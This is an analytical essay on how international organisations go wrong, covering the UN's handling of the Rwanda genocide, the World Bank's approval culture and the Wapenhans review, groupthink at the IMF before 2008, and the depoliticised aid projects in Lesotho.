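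It is much harder to show that this belief drove the decisions. Dobbs describes daily pressure on the peacekeeping department from the United States and other permanent members to avoid another Somalia. An official who feared those governments would have written the same cautious cables as one who feared for the UN's future. Barnett interviewed many of the participants, but mostly after the genocide, when they had good reason to remember their caution as a matter of principle.

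The instruction about evacuations also suggests that headquarters could bend the peacekeeping rules. Headquarters allowed Dallaire to risk his impartiality and exceed his mandate to evacuate foreigners whose governments were demanding their rescue. It seems to have been responding to powerful states more than upholding neutrality, although it may also have thought that saving foreigners posed a much smaller risk to the mission.

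Boutros-Ghali's conduct changed during the genocide. In January and March he threatened to withdraw UNAMIR. In late April he asked for forceful action, and on 4 May he publicly called the killing genocide while important governments still avoided the word. Barnett's explanation fits the Secretariat's behaviour before 19 April much better than its behaviour afterwards. *Global Governance and Genocide in Rwanda* (2002), a review essay on Barnett's book and two others, found the case against the UN fairly convincing but the books just as damning about the leaders and citizens of the most powerful states.

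### What could troops have achieved?

The inquiry believed that a capable force of 2,500 peacekeepers should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres, but UNAMIR lacked training, equipment and unified command. The January raid alone would probably have made little difference. The inquiry noted that 135 guns could not have determined the outcome, and most of the killers used machetes and other simple weapons. It thought the refusal to allow the raid mattered more because it signaled to extremists that UNAMIR would not act firmly.

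The political scientist Alan Kuperman was more pessimistic about what intervention could have achieved after the genocide began. His *Rwanda in Retrospect* (2000) argued that President Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April, and that a large American force would have needed around 40 days to deploy fully. Much of the killing took place in the first few weeks. Kuperman estimated that a realistic US intervention could have saved 75,000 to 125,000 of roughly 500,000 Tutsi victims, or 15 to 25 percent.

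Kuperman's estimate depends heavily on the starting date. UNAMIR had reported organized massacres of Tutsi on 8 April, and foreign evacuation troops were in Kigali within days, so governments had a warning and some soldiers there well before 20 April. Even by his figures, waiting for a cease-fire led to many deaths. He also thought reinforcing UNAMIR before April might have averted the genocide. Belgium's foreign minister had asked Boutros-Ghali for a stronger mandate in February or March (UN records differ on the date), and the inquiry found no sign that the Secretariat had seriously considered it.

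## Pressure to lend and the approval culture at the World Bank

Rwanda was a single case, so people can still argue about whether staff or governments were to blame. The World Bank has made thousands of loans and evaluates each one after paying it out, so researchers can look for a pattern. The Bank lends to the governments of poorer countries for roads, schools, irrigation and many other things, with the stated purpose of reducing poverty. In 1992 an internal review concluded that more and more of its projects were failing. The review put much of the blame on an *approval culture*, which rewards staff more for getting loans approved than for what the loans achieve.

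### From first idea to final rating

The World Bank's *Getting Results* (1993) describes how the Bank makes a loan. Only a government can propose a project, though the idea may come from a Bank mission. Once both sides support the project, the government works out a detailed proposal with the Bank's help. Bank staff then appraise the proposal, checking that it is technically and financially sound, worth its cost, and within the abilities of the agency that will carry it out. The two sides negotiate conditions, and the executive directors, who represent the member states, vote on the loan.

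After the vote, the borrower builds the road or trains the teachers, while Bank staff supervise by reading progress reports and visiting the site. When the Bank has paid out the whole loan, the staff responsible write a completion report. In the early 1990s, a separate evaluation department then checked a sample of these reports and rated the results.

The 1992 review calculated how long the steps had taken in more than 1,400 finished projects:

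| Stage | Average length | What it did for a Bank manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | 18 months | Put a future loan into the lending programme |
| Appraisal and negotiation | 8 months | Led to an approved loan, the achievement that counted most |
| Implementation and supervision | 6 years 3 months | Brought little recognition |
| Final rating | After the last payment | Often came when the manager had moved on |

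On these averages, a manager who started on a project in January 1980 could expect board approval in March 1982 and a completion report in mid-1988. Staff did about 101 weeks of work on a project before approval and only 86 in the six years after it.

A failed project also cost the Bank very little, because borrowing governments guarantee the loans and generally repay them whether or not the project succeeds. A commercial lender with so many bad projects would have seen the losses in its accounts.

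### What the Wapenhans review found

Lewis Preston, the World Bank's new president, set up the review in February 1992 under Willi Wapenhans, a vice-president close to retirement. Its papers are in the *EXC* series, the files of the president's office. The task force went through earlier evaluations, commissioned about 20 background papers, and surveyed and interviewed staff. It also held separate conferences with borrowers, other aid agencies and international contractors.

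It had two measures of failure. Operational staff rated the projects still under way, and the evaluation department rated finished ones.

| Fiscal year | Ongoing projects with major problems | Finished projects rated unsatisfactory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1981 | 11% | 15% |
| 1989 | 13% | 30.5% |
| 1991 | 20% | 37.5% |

Multinational Monitor (1994), a magazine critical of the Bank, reported that more than a third of the Bank's $140 billion in projects were failing. This combines the failure rate for finished projects with the value of projects still under way. Staff had reported major problems in a fifth of the ongoing projects, but finished projects did so much worse that staff may well have been rating their own work too kindly.

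Appraisals were also too optimistic. Projects took seven years on average, compared with the four and a half predicted at appraisal. Wapenhans's final report observed that many staff saw appraisal as a marketing device for securing approval. According to the task force's slides, staff treated the loan as "a culmination, rather than a beginning" and often put the timetable ahead of the need for a committed borrower. Wapenhans told Preston that the Bank measured its record "in commitments and not in developmental achievements!"

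Gautam Kaji, the vice-president for East Asia, wrote that supervision was a "residual task" that staff fitted in among other trips. A decade earlier, staff had spent two thirds of their time on a project after its appraisal, but by 1992 they spent less than half.

Few people at the Bank seem to have been surprised by the Wapenhans report's findings. According to *How the Wapenhans report came to change the World Bank*, by the Independent Evaluation Group, the successor to the evaluation department, the consultations let staff voice concerns they had long known about but not openly acknowledged. Staff had noticed that projects were failing but had little to gain from acting on it, so insulation describes the problem poorly.

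### How much was due to the world economy?

In the 1980s, many borrowers faced a debt crisis and falling prices for their exports. A task force study of 1,715 projects, which the World Bank summarized in 1993, found that the chance of success fell by two percentage points for each point that a country's growth slowed or international interest rates rose. The share of finished projects rated satisfactory had fallen by 22 points. If the effects add up, growth three points lower and interest rates four points higher would account for 14 of those points.

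A memo of December 1992 in the World Bank's *EXC* files also points to conditions in the borrowing countries. Where governments were not reforming their economies, 41 percent of projects had problems. The figure was 18 percent where the Bank was financing reforms and 10 percent where governments were reforming without it. However, Bank staff rated the projects and may have been more generous to governments that followed the Bank's advice.

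The task force tested whether haste produced bad projects. Its draft note, also in the World Bank's *EXC* series, compared 1,478 finished projects and found that unsatisfactory ones had taken longer to prepare, appraise and negotiate than satisfactory ones (864 days, against 771). The board approved 44 percent of the projects in the last three months of the fiscal year, when staff were rushing to finish, and these did slightly better than the rest (77 percent satisfactory, against 72 percent).

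This is evidence against the crude view that slower preparation leads to better projects. It doesn't show that the approval culture was harmless, because a difficult project in a badly run country takes longer to prepare and is also more likely to fail. The note also measured only time pressure and left out cases such as Tanzania in the 1970s, where the Bank lent even though some of its managers doubted that projects could succeed.

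The economic and cultural explanations overlap. The Bank is not to blame for a drought or a fall in the price of cocoa, but its appraisals are supposed to account for the possible effects of such events. The task force found that appraisals almost always left out economic shocks and implementation problems. Staff trying to get a loan through the board have little reason to describe in detail how it might go wrong.

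### The Sardar Sarovar dam

In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam, on the Narmada river in Gujarat, and its canals. Since 1980, the Bank's rules had required projects that displaced people to have a plan for resettling them. The board approved the loan without an adequate plan, although the reservoir would flood the homes of at least 100,000 people. India's environment ministry did not clear the project until 1987, and only on condition that further studies follow.

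After years of protest by villagers and campaigners, the Bank commissioned its first independent review of a project. Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, led it with the Canadian lawyer Thomas Berger. They reported in June 1992 that the Bank had never properly appraised the project's effects on people or the environment. When India missed deadlines for resettlement plans and studies, the Bank usually set new ones. Morse and Berger concluded that proper resettlement was impossible under existing conditions and advised the Bank to step back from the project.

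The repeated extensions look like the normalization of deviance, since each missed deadline made the next easier to accept. But they also had the support of India's central government and the state of Gujarat, which badly wanted the dam. That October, a majority of the executive directors voted to continue with new conditions, over the objections of the United States, Japan, Germany and others. In March 1993, with a deadline for those conditions approaching, India gave up the rest of the loan, and it later finished the dam without the Bank.

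### Weaver's "hypocrisy trap"

The Bank had good rules on resettlement but made a loan that broke them. The political scientist Catherine Weaver argues in *Hypocrisy Trap* (2008) that such gaps between policy and lending are a normal result of the Bank's dependence on groups that want incompatible things. Rich governments and campaigners want protection for the poor and the environment, while borrowing governments want money quickly and with few conditions. Staff have their own beliefs about good development work, many of which they learned in economics departments. The Bank can keep everyone's support for a while by satisfying some groups with policies and others with loans.

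Headquarters staff who write a policy may believe in it completely, while colleagues with a lending target apply as little of it as they can. Weaver calls this hypocrisy without meaning that officials are lying. It becomes a trap when outsiders expose the gap between policy and practice. The Bank then announces a reform to restore its reputation, but the reform is another promise that staff have to carry out under the same conflicting pressures.

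The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group and long-standing opponent of the Bank, described much the same pattern in *CSIS Study Critical Of World Bank, Other Development Banks*. It accused the Bank of making "contradictory promises to different constituencies". For example, the Bank told borrowers that loans would become simpler and faster.

The thesis explains well why a new policy can change so little. Its weakness is that a gap between words and deeds can have other explanations. An ambitious organization will always fall short of some of its aims, and change may just take time. To judge whether the thesis applies, one has to check whether reforms changed staff incentives.

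### What the reforms of the 1990s changed

The World Bank changed some of its practices, at least on paper. Preston's 1993 action plan contained 86 measures, according to GAO's *World Bank Reforms* (1994), a report by auditors for the US Congress. The Bank gave more weight in promotions to managing existing projects. If a project had been in trouble for more than 12 months, managers now had to agree on a plan with the borrower, and to cancel or restructure the project if the plan failed. The board created an Inspection Panel, to which people harmed by a project could complain directly.

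Earlier experience in Brazil suggested that the Bank could clean up a troubled project portfolio. In fiscal 1990, a third of the Bank's 81 projects there were in serious difficulty. The Bank and a new Brazilian government ended five and redesigned 14.

The Independent Evaluation Group credits the Wapenhans report with lasting changes, including ratings of a project's quality at entry and of how well it is supervised. The reforms also produced a group that checked the quality of projects, which the Bank later disbanded. The evaluators work for the Bank and wrote partly to show the value of evaluation, but the ratings are still in use.

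The incentives were harder to change. During a reorganization later in the decade, the Environmental Defense Fund cited internal studies that found loan approval was more of "a proxy for development success" the higher one went in the Bank. The group was not neutral, but the studies were the Bank's own. If they were right, new promotion rules had not been enough. Either managers still believed that lending was the real work, which would be a matter of culture, or they continued to reward it informally despite the rules.

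### Did member states want it this way?

Preston fully agreed with the task force's basic conclusion that the Bank had to change its values, but he did not think changing the staff's values would be enough. In a memo to the chairman of the board's audit committee, he wrote that the preference for lending was as deeply rooted among executive directors and borrowers as among his managers. Changing it would also require "an understanding with and support from our shareholders and borrowers". The task force's members knew this too. In September 1992 one of them, Peter Richardson, suggested adding a few words to the report so that top management could tell the board "that they too must change".

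Finance ministers in borrowing countries have reason to want more lending, because the money arrives soon and somebody else will probably have to repay it. Bank managers face much the same timeline. Rich governments may also want large loans for countries they are trying to help. The Bank's directors have the most power at approval, because that is when they vote. Devex's *Is the World Bank too focused on project approval* reports a complaint that staff have to "bullet-proof" projects before the board sees them. Sara Aviel, then the US alternate director, said that this front-loading created some of the wrong incentives.

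Some of the pressure to lend came from outside the Bank, but member states probably explain the volume of lending better than they explain the poor design of the projects. Borrowers told the task force that projects reflected the Bank's priorities more than their own needs. Preston accepted the criticism and admitted that staff applied many of the Bank's initiatives "too routinely", with too little regard for differences between countries. This is a fair description of bureaucratic universalism, and governments that only wanted more money had no reason to ask for such uniform treatment.

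### Faster approvals since 2023

Ajay Banga became president in June 2023 and made speed a priority. The Center for Global Development quotes him as saying that projects took 27 months on average before the Bank paid out a dollar, and that the first benefits often took more than ten years. Approval alone, from the first talks with a government to the board's vote, took 19 months. The World Bank (2024) reported that it had cut this to 16 months by October 2024 and was aiming for 12. In a later statement, the Bank said approval took under 13 months, and only 30 days for some projects.

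There is a good case for faster approval. A clinic that opens two years late is no use to people who were ill in the meantime, and the 1992 figures are no evidence that long preparation makes a project succeed. Staff spend some of that time on documents that protect them from criticism. But faster approval removes only part of the delay. Gokulan's *World Bank aims to further cut project approval time for countries* reports that Banga told a conference in Dubai that the first payment came another nine or ten months after the vote.

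Outcome ratings were fairly high when the drive began. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) rated 84 percent of projects that closed in fiscal 2023 moderately satisfactory or better, up from 68 percent ten years earlier. Most of the improvement came before 2020. The average has since held steady, even though the Bank has moved more of its work into countries affected by conflict, where projects tend to do worse.

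These figures are not directly comparable with those of 1991, because the evaluators then chose between "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" and now use a six-point scale. They are also based on reports by the Bank's own operational staff, which the evaluators check. Reports on troubled projects tend to arrive late, so early figures are often too high. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2022* (2022) gives an initial figure of 88 percent for projects that closed in fiscal 2020. That figure later fell to 83 percent. A similar correction would lower the 2023 figure to about 79 percent. In more than a third of the projects that closed that year, monitoring was too weak to earn a good rating, which makes their reported results less certain.

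The old imbalance between preparation and supervision persists. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Learning in World Bank Lending* found that the Bank's formal process still directs attention to producing reports. The Independent Evaluation Group noted in March 2025 that this process offers opportunities for learning mainly during preparation, although staff also learn much informally from colleagues. Banga has replaced the Bank's previous scorecard with one of 22 measures that focus on outcomes, which might in time give managers achievements other than approvals to report. The Bretton Woods Project's critical quarterly, *Bretton Woods Observer Summer 2026* (2026), titled its article on the scorecard's midterm review "More data, uncertain outcomes".

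These ratings cannot show whether faster approval has lowered the quality of projects, because the projects closed before approvals sped up. Some quick loans, such as those that support a government's budget, will have ratings fairly soon. But if an ordinary project still takes about six years from approval to closing, most of those the board approved in 2025 will not close until around 2031, after Banga's five-year term ends in 2028.

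## What happens when staff share one professional training

Weaver traced many of the World Bank staff's beliefs to economics departments. An organization that hires mostly from such departments brings in those beliefs with its new staff, before its own rules and rewards affect them. *Professional homogeneity* is the extent to which staff share the same training, usually in one subject and often at the same few universities. Barnett and Finnemore considered it one cause of insulation. The best evidence on whether they were right comes from the IMF, which economists dominate.

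Staff can share a professional training even if they differ in nationality, class and gender. An office could employ people from a hundred countries, half of them women and many from poor families, and still be professionally homogeneous if they all had doctorates in economics from a dozen American and British universities. Staff can also be alike in nationality, class and gender but professionally diverse, as in an office of middle-class Norwegian men who had trained as nurses, lawyers and engineers.

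### Hiring, shared models and promotion

Shared training can shape policy through recruitment, promotion, and a common model of cause and effect. Suppose the imaginary vaccine agency hires most of its staff from three schools of public health because its managers studied there and trust their old professors' recommendations. When the schools start teaching a new theory, new recruits bring it into the agency without any government having a chance to vote on it.

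The recruits have all learned that children go unvaccinated because vaccine doesn't reach them, so when parents in one district hide their children from the nurses, staff see a supply problem and send more refrigerators. A colleague trained in anthropology suggests asking the parents what they are afraid of. Her supervisors don't regard interviews with 20 families as proper evidence, and at the next round of promotions they choose someone who has built a good model of refrigerator breakdowns. They may like her, but they reward what they learned to recognize as good work, and ambitious newcomers will notice which work gets people promoted.

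Staff with the same training can still disagree. Lang (2024) argues in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* that individual staff members have ideological biases that materially affect their decisions. A profession also needs positions from which to apply its ideas. *The Power of Economists within the State* compares national governments and attributes much of the variation in market-oriented reform to how firmly each country had established economists in its bureaucracy. If the same is true of international organizations, hiring a few dissenting specialists into a marginal unit will not change much.

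### How capital controls became heresy at the IMF

Capital controls, such as a tax on foreign deposits, limit the movement of money across a country's borders. They can stop investors from pulling out all at once, but they can also keep out money that a country needs. The IMF's rules have allowed members to use them since its founding in 1945 and have hardly changed. Yet the staff came to see the controls as heresy in the 1980s and 1990s, as the political scientist Jeffrey Chwieroth (2010) describes in *Capital ideas*.

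According to *Normative change from within* (Chwieroth, 2008), IMF staff began encouraging governments to lift their capital controls in the mid-1980s, when neither the IMF's management nor its member states were actively urging the staff to do so. Chwieroth attributes the change largely to recruitment, adaptation and learning inside the organization, whereas the usual explanation is that American banks and the US Treasury wanted foreign markets open. Training matters most in recruitment. As economists who had learned to see controls as useful protection retired, the IMF replaced them with economists who had learned that capital should be free to go where it earns most. Governments kept their formal right to use controls but now had to defend them to staff who thought they were a mistake.

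Staff who shared the new consensus still disagreed about how fast countries should liberalize. "Gradualists" wanted countries to open up slowly, while others wanted a "big bang". According to Chwieroth, individual staff members who championed either side played a critical role in this debate. Their shared training seems to have narrowed the debate to the question of speed without settling it.

Member states also played a part. By Chwieroth's account, they gave the staff considerable discretion, which they could presumably have taken back. Many governments also came to share the staff's view. In a separate study, Chwieroth coded the professional training of more than 1,500 policymakers in 29 emerging markets, and argued that a coherent team of neoliberal (strongly free-market) economists in government was a critical cause of liberalization. It is hard to tell which caused which, because a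 president who already wants to open the economy will tend to appoint economists who agree. In *The International Monetary Fund and Capital Account Liberalization*, Moschella emphasizes both the staff's culture and how widely people outside the IMF accepted the idea, and considers the attempt to make it an official norm a failure.

The staff later changed their minds again. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Advice on Capital Flows* attributes the change to research by IMF staff, shifting views in the economics profession, and perhaps most of all the financial crises that began in the mid-1990s. In 2012 the IMF adopted an official position that accepted capital controls in some circumstances, which it updated in 2022. Breen's *The IMF, Financial Regulation, and Capital Controls* describes such changes as gradual and often subject to political differences among members. A homogeneous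 staff can evidently learn from experience, but in this case it took more than 15 years.

### Easier loans for like-minded governments

If staff judge policies by what they learned at university, they may also trust a finance minister who learned the same things. Countries that borrow from the IMF usually have to accept conditions, such as a limit on their budget deficit. In *Playing Favorites* (2014), Stephen Nelson examined whether the terms depended on how closely the borrowers' beliefs matched those of the staff.

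Nelson studied IMF loans from 1980 to 2000. He inferred the beliefs of each country's top economic officials from their education and careers, and assumed that the IMF's outlook was neoliberal throughout. Governments with officials who shared that outlook received more generous loans with less demanding conditions, and the IMF enforced those conditions less strictly. He concluded that IMF lending was systematically biased, largely because of shared beliefs.

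Some of this leniency may be sound judgment rather than favouritism. A government of free-market economists may need fewer conditions because it has already made the reforms the IMF would otherwise demand. This explains the lenient enforcement less well, since a government that misses its targets gives the IMF a reason to be stricter. Political influence is harder to rule out, because powerful member states sometimes want the IMF to be lenient with their allies, which may also be the countries that appoint American-trained economists.

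Nelson's assumption that the IMF's outlook was stable also fits poorly with Chwieroth's account, in which the staff were changing their minds about capital controls during the same years. If the IMF was moving towards free-market views, a minister whose beliefs stayed the same would have been closer to the staff in 1995 than in 1980, and Nelson's measure would not capture this. Nelson presents preliminary statistical evidence that the favouritism continued after 2008 in *Implications, Extensions, and Speculations*, the last chapter of a later book.

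### Groupthink before the 2008 crisis

One of the IMF's main jobs is to warn its members of economic danger. It publishes forecasts for the world economy and regularly sends teams to examine individual countries. In April 2007 it expected world growth to "continue to be strong", and that August its management still called the outlook "very favorable". By then American mortgage lenders were already failing, and the worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed.

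The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) tried to explain why the IMF had not warned of the crisis. The office is part of the IMF but works independently of its management. Its evaluators expected the staff to have noticed the risks that made a crisis possible, but not to have predicted the crisis itself. They read internal documents and interviewed staff, board members and national officials.

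Among other things, they blamed a high degree of *groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the tendency of similar, close-knit people to consider a problem only within a shared set of assumptions. The staff were a cohesive group of macroeconomists, who study whole economies rather than particular firms or markets. Most believed that market discipline would keep large banks out of serious trouble and that rich countries were unlikely to have financial crises.

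Their models made these beliefs hard to question. The models that macroeconomists most admired represented money and asset markets only crudely, so they could explain little about how failing banks might bring down an economy. In 2009 the IMF's chief economist, Olivier Blanchard, admitted that until recently he had considered the business of banks "an issue of relatively little importance" for economic fluctuations.

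Staff also failed to act on evidence from their own colleagues. An internal analysis in 2006 showed that the US trade and payments deficit closely followed household borrowing and had little to do with the government's budget. The IMF still kept telling the US government to reduce its budget deficit and paid little attention to household debt. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, had warned publicly that new financial products could leave countries more exposed to a crisis and that lending between banks might freeze. His warning had no effect on the IMF's work programme. Most people who offered the evaluators an explanation said that colleagues had thought such a crisis very unlikely, though some blamed rivalry over who should handle financial issues.

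Iceland is the most embarrassing example for the IMF. The country's banks grew from about the size of its annual output in 2003 to almost ten times that size. In early 2007, an IMF task force on financial analysis cited the organization's work on Iceland as a model and concluded that hedging and generally sound balance sheets had made the system fairly robust. The three largest banks collapsed in October 2008.

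The evaluators found signs that the IMF rewarded conformity. Several senior staff members told them that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", while staff saw that colleagues were not penalized for conventional assessments that proved wrong. Macroeconomists on the country teams undervalued the IMF's financial specialists. Almost half of the country economists in one survey seldom or never used the Global Financial Stability Report, where many of the relevant risks had appeared. The same office reviewed the IMF's research in 2011. According to Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011), academics and national officials told the reviewers that its conclusions were "predetermined". Most staff who answered the review's survey agreed that their findings had to match the IMF's views.

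### Was it their training?

In the IMF's *Staff Response* (2011), the staff accepted that they had failed to warn of the financial crisis, but they did not accept that groupthink was the reason, calling groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had considered contrary views and wrongly preferred the much larger body of evidence on the other side. They added that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also missed the crisis, and that the few people whose foresight the evaluators praised were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities.

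This objection is strong because it shows that people with economics degrees could see the danger, and that hiring bankers would not have guaranteed a warning. But Rajan specialized in banking and finance, so he had learned to look at the part of the economy that his colleagues' models left out. The objection also does not address the evidence about careers, because an organization may employ people who see a danger and still discourage them from pressing the point.

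The IMF's treatment of Ireland and the United Kingdom suggests that training was not the only influence on its staff. The same unit covered both countries, which had similar property booms. It pointed out that Irish banks were exposed to an overheated housing market, but it worried about British house prices mainly because a fall might reduce consumer spending. The IMF was often blunter with smaller rich countries and emerging economies than with the United States and Britain, although the staff covering them all had much the same training.

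Some of the difference was due to pressure from governments. Between 2004 and 2007, the United States refused repeated requests for a full examination of its financial system. IMF staff reported no overt American pressure to change their conclusions, but some other large rich countries pushed them hard to tone down criticism. Other staff censored themselves, and one told the evaluators, "you're owned by these governments." In 2001 the IMF launched an exercise to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis. As early as 2003 or 2004, some senior staff and board members suggested including rich countries, but the IMF didn't do so until 2009. Some senior staff explained that telling those governments they were on the list would have been uncomfortable.

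Professional respect probably made this deference easier. The evaluators thought IMF staff were sometimes "in awe of" the American and British authorities, who had better banking data and many highly qualified economists. They called this a possible case of "intellectual capture". Staff may have believed the US Federal Reserve because it was powerful, because it knew more, or because its economists thought like them. The evaluation cannot separate these motives, and the evaluators acknowledged that they had weighed the causes by judgement.

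### What shared training is good for

A country running out of foreign currency may need an IMF loan within weeks. IMF economists who use the same terms and methods can examine its accounts and agree on a programme without first debating how to define a budget deficit. A common method also lets them compare countries, and a government that suspects unfair treatment can check how the IMF judged its neighbours. Many of the national officials the evaluators interviewed praised the staff's competence, even though almost all thought the IMF had given too little warning.

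The exercise on emerging economies applied a common method to data from September 2007. It gave a rating of moderately or highly vulnerable to every country in the group that later asked for an IMF programme. This result is impressive only if the exercise did not give the same rating to most of the countries that stayed out of trouble. Still, standard indicators were clearly useful where the danger came from familiar causes, such as large foreign debts.

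A strong profession may also protect officials from politicians. Dahlström and Lapuente argue in *Organizing Leviathan* that when national governments recruit on merit, officials' careers depend on their professional peers instead of on politicians. An IMF economist whose work other economists respect can find another job, and so has less reason to fear an angry minister. But an organization can recruit on merit from several professions, since lawyers and statisticians have peers too. Before 2008, this protection was weakest where IMF economists most needed it, because many of the peers whose judgement they respected worked for the governments they were supposed to examine.

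### What happens when staff become more varied

The evaluators recommended hiring more financial specialists, analysts with market experience, and economists who had made policy. In 1999, an external review had recommended more financial expertise and outside experience, partly to counter conformity. In 2011, the IMF's staff agreed that greater diversity was desirable but denied that the crisis had shown the need for it.

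Some of the most careful recent evidence on staff diversity is about women at the World Bank rather than people with different training. The Bank requires "gender mainstreaming", which means considering how a project will affect women and men throughout its design and management. Heinzel, Weaver and Jorgensen studied whether having more women on the staff made a difference in *Bureaucratic representation and gender mainstreaming in international organizations*. According to Boston University's *Seminar Summary* (2023), they collected data on the nationality, education and gender of staff from 2000 to 2021, partly from LinkedIn and dissertation databases, and combined these with the Bank's project documents. More than half of the projects missed their gender targets.

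The researchers measured success with the Bank's own Gender Mainstreaming Index. According to a Center for Global Development summary, project leaders of both sexes responded to the policy by including more activities related to gender. Projects led by women scored significantly higher, with more attention to gender in their objectives, main activities and monitoring. In early results, having at least one female leader raised a project's score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers also found a "contagion" effect, in which having more women in a unit influenced how their male colleagues worked.

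Women may have chosen, or received, the projects where gender mattered most, such as girls' schools. Heinzel and colleagues therefore used the number of leaders on each project as a statistical substitute for the presence of a woman. A project with three leaders is more likely to include a woman than a project with one, and they saw no other reason for the number of leaders to affect its attention to gender. I find this only partly convincing, because a larger group of leaders may also have more time to satisfy every Bank policy. The researchers also ran a survey experiment among staff.

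The study shows that women leaders affect how staff design and monitor projects, but it doesn't show an effect on what the projects achieve. A farm loan programme can score well because it has a target for women borrowers and a plan to count them, even if few women ever receive a loan. The study also doesn't show what would happen if the Bank hired fewer economists, since many of the women may be economists. But its data include education as well as gender, so researchers could combine them with the Independent Evaluation Group's ratings of finished projects to test whether projects led by economists do better or worse than those led by engineers or sociologists.

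## Presenting political choices as technical ones

Barnett and Finnemore took their example of insulation at the World Bank, in which economists misread Lesotho, from the anthropologist James Ferguson. In *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), Ferguson argued more broadly that by treating poverty in Lesotho as a technical problem, aid agencies kept politics out of sight while their project strengthened an unelected government.

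Researchers use *depoliticization* to mean presenting a choice between contested values or interests as a technical matter. In *Why International Organizations Hate Politics* (2021), the political scientists Maertens and Louis write that everyone who studies these organizations has heard "We don't do politics!" They themselves heard it from government delegates as well as staff.

### A test for technical questions

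A question is technical if people with different interests would agree on the answer once they knew the facts. Suppose the vaccine agency wants to know which of two refrigerators stays colder in a power cut. Even the manufacturer of the worse one would have to accept the thermometer readings. But if the agency has only one refrigerator, it must choose whether to send it to a large town or a remote valley. Staff can estimate how many children each choice would save, and parents in the valley may believe the estimates and still object.

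Many decisions involve both technical and political questions. Doctors can establish that asbestos causes cancer, but people who accept this may still disagree about a ban because some of them would lose their jobs. Likewise, researchers may use tests to estimate how dangerous an AI system is, but the results don't settle how much danger is acceptable. Because nobody is ever fully informed, asking whether informed people would still disagree only approximately separates the two kinds of question. One has to see who still objects once the facts are known, and what they stand to lose.

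Depoliticization also differs from lying. Officials would be lying if they said the valley's road was too rough for the refrigerator when they knew it wasn't. But if they truthfully report that the town has more children and call their decision "needs-based", they are presenting a choice as a calculation, perhaps without noticing.

### How the World Bank described Lesotho

Lesotho is a small, mountainous country surrounded by South Africa. In the 1970s, its people lived largely on the wages of men who worked in South African mines. Colin Murray wrote in 1980 that perhaps 200,000 of the country's 1.25 million people had regular jobs across the border. Migrants' earnings supplied about 70 percent of average rural household income, and crops about 6 percent.

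The World Bank's (1975) report on Lesotho's economy was based on a visit by two men in mid-1973 and a return visit by one of them the next March. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), an anonymous reader's account of Ferguson's book, the report described a "traditional subsistence peasant society" in which poor soil and failed crops drove young men abroad. It recommended better farming and better access to markets. Ferguson replied that mining had been central to the economy for more than a century. Families knew where the market was and what a cow would fetch there, but they rarely sold cattle because they kept them as savings for old age and to pay bridewealth.

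Ferguson was partly unfair to the Bank. Neveling, in *The Political Economy Machinery* (2017), reread the report and found that the Bank had said 60 percent of Lesotho's male labour force was in South Africa. The Bank also discussed the harm to families and urged the government to help migrants affected by stricter South African immigration laws. The decline in farming was also real, since the 1970 maize harvest was half that of 1960.

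The Bank's economists knew about migration but still looked to farming for much of the remedy. *Socio-Economic Structure and Traditional Authorities in Lesotho* reports that farm households in one area, Thaba Bosiu, got 19 percent of their income from crops and livestock and 59 percent from migrant labour. Doubling the farms' output would have helped these families about as much as raising migrants' wages by a third. However, the Bank could lend for cattle breeding but had no say over wages in South African mines. Its staff also advanced their careers by getting loans approved, so they had little reason to dwell on problems that loans could not solve.

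Ferguson's point about Lesotho's government is harder to answer. In 1970 Prime Minister Leabua Jonathan annulled an election that his party seemed to be losing and suspended the constitution. In a passage that Cochrane quotes in *Constructing “Development” (Ferguson, 1990)*, Ferguson says aid experts knew that the government was unpopular and unelected, but that this was "necessarily left unspoken" in a World Bank report. The Bank's leaders had the information later, because the World Bank's *Travel briefs, Lesotho* (1980), a folder for a visit by its president, includes a US State Department note on the annulled election.

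Member states shared responsibility for this silence. The Bank's founding treaty, which governments wrote, forbids its officers to interfere in a member's political affairs and lets only economic considerations influence their decisions.

### The Thaba-Tseka project

The Thaba-Tseka project ran from 1975 to 1984 in Lesotho's mountains, where 90 percent of the land was suitable only for grazing, according to Ludewig's *Reading Notes*. Canada, Britain, the World Bank and Lesotho's government funded it. The planners wanted to divide the range into eight blocks of 4,000 hectares, control grazing and introduce better animals. They first built a road and a regional centre, then expanded the project into a general rural development programme.

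The planners had overlooked the law, which gave the project no power to limit herds or keep anyone's animals off the range, as Ferguson points out in the extracts in Cochrane's *Practicing "Development"* (Ferguson, 1990). With a chief's permission, the project fenced 1,500 hectares for a grazing association, which opened in August 1979 and admitted only owners of high-quality animals. A Canadian evaluation called it "an outstanding achievement". By the end of the next year, people had cut the fence, stolen the gates and burned down the manager's office.

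Stock owners had already told officials why they did not want improved breeds. The animals were less hardy and needed fodder, which was expensive to buy, and growing it would take up land that families needed for food. Officials almost always recorded these objections as a lack of understanding. But the owners objected because they would have to buy fodder or give up land to grow it, and further explanation would not have changed that.

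The woodlot and pony projects also failed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government confiscated some of the best fields for them without compensation and took land from its political enemies. People uprooted the saplings and drove the ponies off cliffs.

The project also recruited hundreds of labourers through Village Development Committees, which were organs of the ruling party. Villagers often alleged that party supporters got the jobs. When Ferguson asked him about this in 1983, the project's coordinator seemed genuinely unaware of the committees' political role and said, "We can't afford to get involved with politics."

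### Did the project extend state power?

Ferguson concluded that the project failed to transform farming but extended the state's presence, with a new district capital, more officials and more soldiers. He did not claim that the planners had intended this, nor did he think the government had gained firm control. Speaking to Gilman and Ticktin in *Humanity interview with James Ferguson, pt. 1*, he described a state with "more offices, more people on the payroll" that could still control very little.

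The evidence for this is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that technical language was the cause. The road would have carried soldiers however the planners described it, and the government had its own reasons for wanting it. The language probably mattered more to the donors, who could pay for range management without having to defend a prime minister who had annulled an election.

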